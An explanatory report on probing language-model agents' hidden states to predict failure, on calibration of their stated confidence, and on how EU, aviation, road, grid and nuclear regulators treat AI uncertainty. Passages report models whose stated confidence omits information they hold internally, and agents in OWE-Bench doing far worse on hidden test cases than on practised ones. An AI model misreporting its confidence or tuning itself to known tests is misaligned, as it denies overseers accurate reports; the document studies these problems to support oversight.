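A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Building a probe takes four steps:

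1. Let the agent attempt several hundred tasks whose outcomes software can check, and store the hidden states at chosen points, such as the end of each command.
2. Label each attempt 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed.
3. Fit weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) predicts the labels from the hidden states h. The curve σ is the one used in Platt scaling.
4. Test the probe on tasks it has never met.

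The last step is easy to get wrong. If attempts at the same task are in both the training and test sets, the probe can score well by recognising the task. Kirin (2026) reports in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* that a similar leak inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model.

### Probes on agents that write commands and code

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested probes on three open coding models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters. The agents had up to ten turns to complete a task with Linux commands, database queries or Python code. Their success rates ranged from 22.5 to 71.3 per cent.

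The main probe used the last layer's hidden state at the end of each action. It averaged these states over the run, except the one for the final "submit", and compressed the average to 64 numbers. A second method measured how far the hidden states moved from one point in the run to the next. Mammen and colleagues compared both with methods that use only the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The table shows AUROC, averaged over the three models.

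| Method | Linux | Database | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 48 features of the token probabilities | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Movement of hidden states | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states at the agent's actions | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The action probe averaged 0.76 overall, compared with 0.70 for the 48 features. Measuring how the hidden states moved also averaged 0.70, so looking inside the model helped only when the method measured the right thing. In six of the nine combinations of model and task, a method based on token probabilities had the lowest ECE. One of these had an ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52, which is close to chance and very similar to agent B's result.

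The study did not test stated confidence, so it can't show whether a probe works better than asking the model how sure it is. It also scored whole runs, so an operator could use the score to hold back finished work, but the study doesn't show that the probe would give a warning halfway through. The probe takes less than 0.05 milliseconds because the model computes the hidden states anyway.

Earlier work mostly covered single steps. Mammen and colleagues cite Subramani and colleagues (2025), who compared a model's layers to estimate confidence in tool use, and Healy and colleagues (2026), who looked for signs of hallucinated tool choices. For longer tasks, Silva, Tu and Monperrus trained probes to predict whether the program an agent was editing would pass its tests at that moment (*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, 2026). The best AUROC was 0.83, across 22,714 runs with two models.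 The signal was strongest in the middle layers, so Mammen and colleagues may have missed some of it by using the last layer.

### Information that does not reach the stated number

If a probe predicts failure better than the model's stated confidence does, the network contains information about its chance of failure that is missing from that stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compared probes with stated confidence on questions about future events.

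| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

For the first model, the probe only corrected the scale, which Platt scaling might have done as well. GLM-4.5-Air provides better evidence of hidden information, because the probe's lead in AUROC remained after the researchers removed forecasts whose reasoning had already revealed a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the lead that remained after a similar check could be due to chance.

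The comparison also gives the probe an advantage, because it was trained on nearly 12,000 labelled forecasts while the stated figures were left uncorrected. When *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) applied Platt scaling to both kinds of estimate, the best probe had a Brier score of 0.184 and the best output-based measure 0.187.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced the source of inflated confidence ratings in two models with 3 billion parameters. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced confident wrong answers with the right ones and left the rest of the text unchanged. They used the cases where this lowered the model's confidence to find which parts of the network pushed the rating up.

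The push toward high ratings came mainly from a few components in the middle and late layers, which were largely the same across different sets of questions. Cutting 3,000 connections, under 0.6 per cent of the total, removed about three quarters of the preference for high ratings. These components responded when the model had given an answer, largely regardless of whether it was correct. Subtracting a fixed pattern from the ten most important components cut the ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other. The improvement was smaller on multiple-choice questions.

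A low ECE can again be misleading. In the second model, replacing the components' output with a constant gave an ECE of 0.018, but a milder correction with an ECE of 0.063 had the better Brier score. The constant probably removed some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, along with the overconfidence.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found one pattern in the hidden states that tracks accuracy and another, nearly unrelated pattern that tracks stated confidence. They conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but fails to express it in its stated confidence. If they are right, training the model's stated confidence improves how well it reports a signal it already had. Such training cut the ECE from 0.38 to 0.05 in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026).

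But Miao and Ungar took the model's hidden states at the end of the question, before it had answered. They measured accuracy by how often the model got that question right in 50 attempts. The signal they found shows how hard the question is for the model, and it can't show whether a particular answer is wrong.

### The simpler explanation: hard tasks

After Hathidara's confidence training, an agent recognised hard tasks sooner but was not detectably better at spotting failing attempts. A probe could likewise recognise hard tasks without being able to tell which attempts at them will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate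 has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but only 0.50 among attempts at the same task.

The usual AUROC mixes the two comparisons:

AUROC = w · AUROC(same task) + (1 − w) · AUROC(different tasks)

Here w is the share of success-failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same task. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, w was below 0.07 per cent, so the overall figure measures almost nothing about how well a probe separates successful from failed attempts at the same task. They trained probes on the hidden states after one to ten steps of runs from Silva and colleagues' collection. Within the same task, the average AUROC was 0.51 for both models. For one model, the data were good enough to rule out an AUROC much above 0.55.

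*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) reports a similar result in mathematics. A probe applied after only four tokens of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.85 across problems, in line with published results. The AUROC fell to 0.50 among attempts at the same problem. A probe trained to compare such attempts reached 0.56 at best.

Kirin's results suggest the opposite. When a probe scored pairs of answers to the same logic puzzle, one correct and one wrong, using the first 48 tokens of reasoning, it scored the correct answer higher 74 per cent of the time. Because both answers were to the same question, the question's difficulty can't explain the difference. But the result comes from 73 pairs and one small model of an unusual design, and the same test on school mathematics was inconclusive. A second language model that read only the visible text did about as well, so the probe may have detected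 only what was already visible in the text.

Signs of a failing attempt also become clearer later in a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure from the visible record of agents' work, and in one collection the AUROC within the same task rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Among 17 models in another collection, the AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. The failures a capable agent still has seem harder to predict, as they were for the capable agent in the grid experiments.

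Mammen and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so all their comparisons are between different tasks. Their probe could have worked entirely by detecting how difficult each task was. But it used the whole run, and the models were fairly weak, so it may also have detected something about the individual attempts. Repeating each task ten times would show whether it did.

A difficulty signal is still useful to a dispatcher choosing which of many plans to check, and if the assistant doesn't state it, information is going unreported. But the dispatcher may not need a probe to get it. In one collection, a predictor that used only each task's subject area and difficulty grade had an AUROC of 0.83.

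Deciding whether to stop a plan halfway requires information about that particular attempt. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed computing budget, stopping doubtful ones early helped only if the AUROC within the same task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The required AUROC could be lower on a power grid, where a needless stop may waste minutes and a bad plan may cause a blackout, but an AUROC of 0.51 would be almost useless however those two errors are weighed.

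### Running the task several times

Repeated sampling needs no access to hidden states. For a single question, software can count matching answers. Agreement between runs of an agent is harder to measure, because two runs can differ in every detail and both be right.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tried several ways to compare runs, with five models on tasks such as changing an airline booking. Each task had one main run and three extra ones. One measure was the overlap between the sets of actions in two runs:

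overlap = number of actions in both / number of actions in either

If one run looks up a booking, changes it and issues a refund, and another only looks it up and changes it, the overlap between their actions is two thirds. This measure ignores details such as which booking the agent changed. Another measure used a separate language model to judge whether two runs had reached the same outcome. These two measures were often the best predictors of success. Among the methods that need little computation, asking the model to assess its own run worked best in most settings. No method was reliable in every setting.

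*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) also found that agreement between runs detected failure better than stated confidence did, for all three models it compared. But stated confidence was close to chance or worse, and the AUROC of agreement was only 0.65 for Claude.

Agreement between answers may also make a probe unnecessary. When Kirin had several finished answers to the same question, adding the early probe to a measure of their agreement brought no detectable benefit. But the probe works on a single run and takes far less computing than repeated sampling. Three extra runs quadruple the computing, and Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, puts the usual number of samples at five to ten. If a grid assistant takes two minutes to draft a plan, five drafts take ten minutes one after another. Drafting them in parallel avoids most of the delay but not the extra computing.

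An agent also can't open a real breaker five times to see whether the results agree. The extra runs have to happen in a simulator or stop once the agent has produced a plan. They could all agree and still share a wrong assumption about the grid.

### What a control room would need

To use a probe, an operator needs the model's hidden states, which a vendor selling access over the internet may not provide. An operator who runs an open model locally can access them, though Mammen and colleagues point out that fast serving software normally discards hidden states at once. The vendor could instead run the probe and send its estimate with each recommendation, but the operator would then need enough past estimates and outcomes to check the probe's estimates.

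Labels are a bigger obstacle because a reliable agent produces too few failures, as in confidence training. A grid assistant that makes ten plans a day and fails on one in 1,000 would take about 80 years to reach 290 failures, roughly the number of database failures by the largest model in Mammen and colleagues' study.

Each update to the model may also change the hidden states, so engineers would need to run labelled tasks again to test the old probe, though they might not always have to retrain it. Kirin found that probes for ranking finished answers also worked on closely related versions of the same model. However, a probe can rank answers correctly and still give probabilities that are too high.

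Finally, the operator needs evidence of how probes perform in unfamiliar conditions. When Silva and colleagues applied their probes to another set of programming tasks, AUROC for the main measures of correctness fell by 0.04 to 0.09. The Eternis-Forecaster probe still outperformed stated confidence on two unfamiliar news sources, but on one of them its ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.14. Neither test applied a probe to a different kind of work. A coverage guarantee from conformal prediction would not replace this evidence, because it assumes that new cases resemble the old ones.

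A simulator could test a probe on unfamiliar weather and line failures, just as it could test stated confidence. If the agent attempted each simulated week several times, comparing the attempts would also show whether the probe distinguishes a failing plan from a difficult week.

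## What laws and regulators require

A regulator could require an AI agent to state its confidence in each recommendation, require it to warn when it nears the limits of its competence, or require only that its average accuracy be published. The average alone is of little use, because agents A, B and C in the dispatcher example would all have a published accuracy of 70 per cent, although only C's confidence helps the dispatcher choose what to check.

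The table compares the main rules from the European Union, its aviation safety agency EASA, the United Nations, and NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid.

| Rule | Status | Confidence in each case | Warning at the limits | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Binding from December 2027 at the earliest | No | Not expressly | Yes |
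| EASA guidance on machine learning | Not binding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UN Regulation No. 157, automated lane keeping | Binding where adopted | No | Yes | No |
| NERC standard TOP-010-1(i) | Binding | No | Yes, if alarm software fails | No |

### Which energy and traffic systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. In energy and road traffic, these are safety components used to manage traffic or to supply electricity, gas, heating or water. In July, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) redefined a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Software used only for convenience or efficiency does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

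The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples based on draft guidelines.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without directly changing how it is managed |
| Detecting heavy objects on weak bridges | Predicting when infrastructure needs maintenance |
| Detecting grid anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Warning a grid control centre of a likely outage |

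The outage warning closely resembles the alarms in RTE's competition. The European Commission reasons that the operator decides what to do, that the warning is only one precaution among several, and that a false alarm causes no outage. The last point is true, but it doesn't cover missed alarms. A dispatcher who relies on the warnings may watch the grid less closely, so if one fails to appear, she could notice the problem later than she would have without them.

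The Commission's guidelines list grid anomaly detection as both high-risk and not high-risk, depending on its use. It is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if a human operator checks the anomalies and the system only adds information to the operator's decision. In a control room, the same system often fits both descriptions. The guidelines are not binding, and ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that human oversight alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

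An assistant that recommends switching plans may therefore count as high-risk or not. The closest example, an assistant that gives recommendations and predicts energy consumption, is not high-risk. But a bad switching plan can cut off a hospital, and a poor demand forecast is much less likely to, so there is a good argument for treating them differently.

Articles 13 to 15 of the Act do not apply directly to robotaxis and air traffic agents. The Act leaves the safety of cars and aircraft mainly to the laws for those sectors, which are supposed to include matching requirements "in due course".

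### A postponement and a grace period

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

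Systems already on the market before the new dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The grace period covers new copies of the same design as well as those already sold. A company that sells its first grid assistant in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that design for years without meeting Articles 13 to 15. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change, since retraining can alter which cases an agent gets wrong even if its average accuracy stays the same.

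### What Articles 13, 14 and 15 demand

Under the European Commission's *Article 15* text, a high-risk system must have "an appropriate level of accuracy", and its instructions must declare that level and how the provider measured it. The declared level is an average. A provider could choose a measure that reflects calibration, such as the Brier score, but the article does not require one.

The European Commission's *Article 13* text adds that the instructions must describe "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect accuracy. This is more useful, because the provider of an image classifier that fails in cloudy conditions would have to tell its customers so. But the list leaves out whatever the provider failed to foresee, and the dispatcher gets it in a document, perhaps years before she needs it. She then has to recognise for herself that a particular storm is one of the listed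 circumstances.

Article 13 also requires the instructions to include, where applicable, information that helps customers interpret the system's output. If an agent displays "90 per cent", customers can hardly interpret the figure without knowing how often such claims have been right. A regulator could reasonably read the article as requiring that record in the instructions, though the requirement is not explicit. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", so calibration could become part of the standard tests without a change in the law.

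According to the European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limitations, detect "unexpected performance", override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The article doesn't require the agent to report its uncertainty, although a calibrated confidence display could help them do these things.

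Awareness of automation bias is a weak defence against it. Participants in Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment could see a reliability indicator but mostly kept relying on the software after the storm began. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The stall results in the icing experiment also suggest that the power to override is more useful to an operator who knows when to use it.

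The stop button must halt the system "in a safe state". On a power grid, that means giving the dispatcher enough time and information to take over. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as something robustness "may" include.

### Aviation

EASA comes closest to asking for calibrated confidence. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works with them calls for a system to indicate how reliable its output is, based on measurements or on a calculated level of uncertainty. The system should also monitor whether its inputs are still within the conditions for which its performance holds, and tell users when they are not.

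EASA adds that systems that talk should be able to tell users about their capabilities and limitations, because a human-like conversation can produce "erroneous optimistic confidence". It also wants systems that cooperate with people to propose alternatives and support their positions, as TenneT's GridOptions does for dispatchers. However, the paper sets no numerical limit on miscalibration and no minimum for discrimination, so even agent B could provide the indication.

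A monitor can warn that a system has reached the limits of its operating domain only if someone has defined those limits. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, says that developers have no further guidance on how to define operating domains, and proposes a method. Defining them is hard because a developer can list ranges for visibility and wind and still miss an unusual combination of traffic and weather that the system handles badly, even though every value is within its range.

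In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists questions to put to applicants: whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions", whether the human role is realistic when something goes wrong, and how the company will detect drifting data and declining performance after the system enters service. Each authority has to decide what counts as a good answer. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

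EASA has not finished the binding version of its AI requirements. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications that match the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation. The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves generative AI for later, so it would not cover a language-model assistant for air traffic controllers.

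In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. In some of these operations, the human may be remote or absent. A confidence display doesn't help when no one is in the cockpit to read it, so these systems need a safe way to respond to uncertainty on their own.

### Road vehicles

The rules for automated driving cover warnings in more detail. UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. Many countries apply it, including Japan and the EU countries, but the United States does not. The system must detect when it has to return control to the driver and then issue a "transition demand". If the driver does not respond, the system must wait at least ten seconds before starting a manoeuvre that normally stops the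 car, though a severe failure can shorten the wait.

For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted stretch of motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At speed v, with ten seconds of waiting and steady braking at rate a, the car needs

distance = 10v + v²/(2a)

At 130 kilometres an hour, a vehicle travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared, for a total of 524 metres. A map can easily show the end of a permitted stretch half a kilometre ahead. A camera may not detect a fog bank at that distance, and for such unplanned events the system has to issue its demand only once it detects the problem.

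A robotaxi has no driver to take over. EU approval rules from 2022 for fully automated vehicles require the vehicle to detect the limits of its permitted conditions and bring itself to a safe state. Since 2018, California's permit rules have required makers of driverless cars to certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside the area they were designed for.

All of these rules concern conditions that a manufacturer declares in advance, such as the type of road, the speed and the weather. An agent can be very unsure even when those conditions are met. The Waymo car in Austin was on an ordinary street within its service area when it sent a query about whether the school bus had active signals. Rules about permitted conditions would not have required that query, and they include no test of whether a car sends such queries often enough.

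The San Francisco blackout showed that a fleet may not be safe even if each car stops safely. Rules that assess one vehicle at a time do not measure how many will need help at once.

### Power and nuclear regulators

NERC's standards are mandatory, and in the United States they need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. None of the standards described here was written for AI, but TOP-010-1(i), in force since 2018, requires something like self-reporting. Grid operators must have a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis behind their real-time assessments, including a way to indicate that quality. They must also have a monitor that notifies staff when alarm-processing software fails.

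The second requirement addresses a failure that contributed to the blackout of August 2003. Alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped working and no one in the control room noticed. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The standard ensures that dispatchers do not assume the grid is normal when the alarm system has failed. It does not cover alarm software that is running normally but fails to detect a danger, which is the harder problem with AI. A 2024 NERC white paper on AI in real-time operations offers only non-binding guidance.

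Some in the industry want more than laws and regulators require. *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid* (Knuckey, 2026) lists four requirements drawn from interviews with technology suppliers. One is that an assistant can say "I don't know", and another is that it always gives the same answer to the same question. Identical answers would make an assistant easier to test but not more reliable, since it could give the same wrong answer every time. They would also remove the disagreement between repeated answers that can signal uncertainty.

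Knuckey describes a demonstration in which an assistant refused to open a switch because a circuit breaker had to open first. The refusal is a useful safeguard, but it came from a written procedure, not from an estimate of how likely the assistant was to be wrong. It would not help in a situation the procedure does not cover.

US nuclear regulators have long judged changes to a plant by their effect on safety, whatever the technology. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval before making a change that would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident or of a malfunction in important equipment. An operator who wanted AI to influence such equipment would need some idea of how often the AI fails, and a tested record of its confidence could help provide that. The Commission has been rewriting its rules under a presidential order of May 2025,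 so the details may change.

The Commission's work on AI itself has mostly been guidance. In 2024 it published a joint paper with its British and Canadian counterparts on AI in nuclear applications. The paper distinguishes uses by how autonomous the AI is and what the consequences of failure would be, much as EASA does. By that reasoning, a tool that searches maintenance records needs much less evidence than one that recommends actions to reactor staff.

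### Tests a regulator could set

A regulator that wants AI agents to report their confidence reliably could start by testing calibration separately for each operating condition. These invented results for a grid assistant show why.

| Conditions | Plans | Average confidence | Plans that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950 | 95% | 96% |
| Storm | 50 | 95% | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 95% | 94.2% |

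The overall gap is less than one percentage point, but in storms the assistant is overconfident by 35 points. A tester needs roughly 250 independent cases in each condition to measure a success rate of about 80 per cent to within 5 points either way. The regulator should also require a measure of discrimination, such as AUROC, because agent B would pass without one.

The missed-warning rate is the share of failures that came without a warning in time to act. For the winner of the 2021 grid competition it was three in eight, or 38 per cent, but with so few failures the true rate could be from about 9 to 76 per cent. A tester needs 29 failures in a row, each preceded by a valid warning, to show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent misses no more than one failure in ten.

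Handover load is the work that an agent's requests create for people. A regulator could simulate a citywide blackout or an earthquake and measure how long the last vehicle waits for an answer. If 1,000 cars ask at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, as in the earlier example, a one-minute limit on that wait would require 500 assistants.

The last two tests need to go together. An agent can avoid missed warnings by warning all the time, but this would increase its handover load. It can cut its handover load by never asking for help, but it would then miss warnings. The test scenarios should also stay hidden from the developers, since the agents in *OWE-Bench* did far worse on hidden cases than on those they had practised on.

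### Cost, secrecy and too few failures

Companies will object to the cost. The Omnibus describes the burden of complying with the AI Act as heavier than expected. Running 250 simulated plans costs little, but building a simulator that resembles the real grid and repeating the tests after every major update are expensive. EASA sensibly suggests limiting the effort according to the risk and how far people rely on the output. It says that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need formal qualification. A regulator would have to make sure that this verification happens, because a tired dispatcher could approve every plan without checking it.

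Trade secrecy is a weaker objection. The seven companies that answered Senator Markey's inquiry withheld how often people step in. A regulator could inspect the raw records in confidence and publish only the results for each condition, without revealing how the agent works or the level of doubt at which it asks for help. These tests would also avoid Waymo's objection to raw counts, because they measure whether the requests were timely and how much work they caused.

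The shortage of failures is the most serious problem. An assistant that drafts ten plans a day and fails once in 1,000 plans would take about eight years to produce 29 failures, and its developer would have replaced it by then. Regulators could pool records from several operators who use the same version, or they could have the assistant draft plans that nobody carries out and check those in a simulator. The Omnibus also allows more testing of high-risk systems in real-world conditions, including AI in vehicles and aircraft where member states permit it.

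None of these would soon provide enough evidence for a claim of 99.9 per cent. Until that evidence exists, a regulator could let an agent act without a check only where a mistake would do little harm or a separate safeguard limits the damage, as the automatic shutdown does for the hydrogen predictor.
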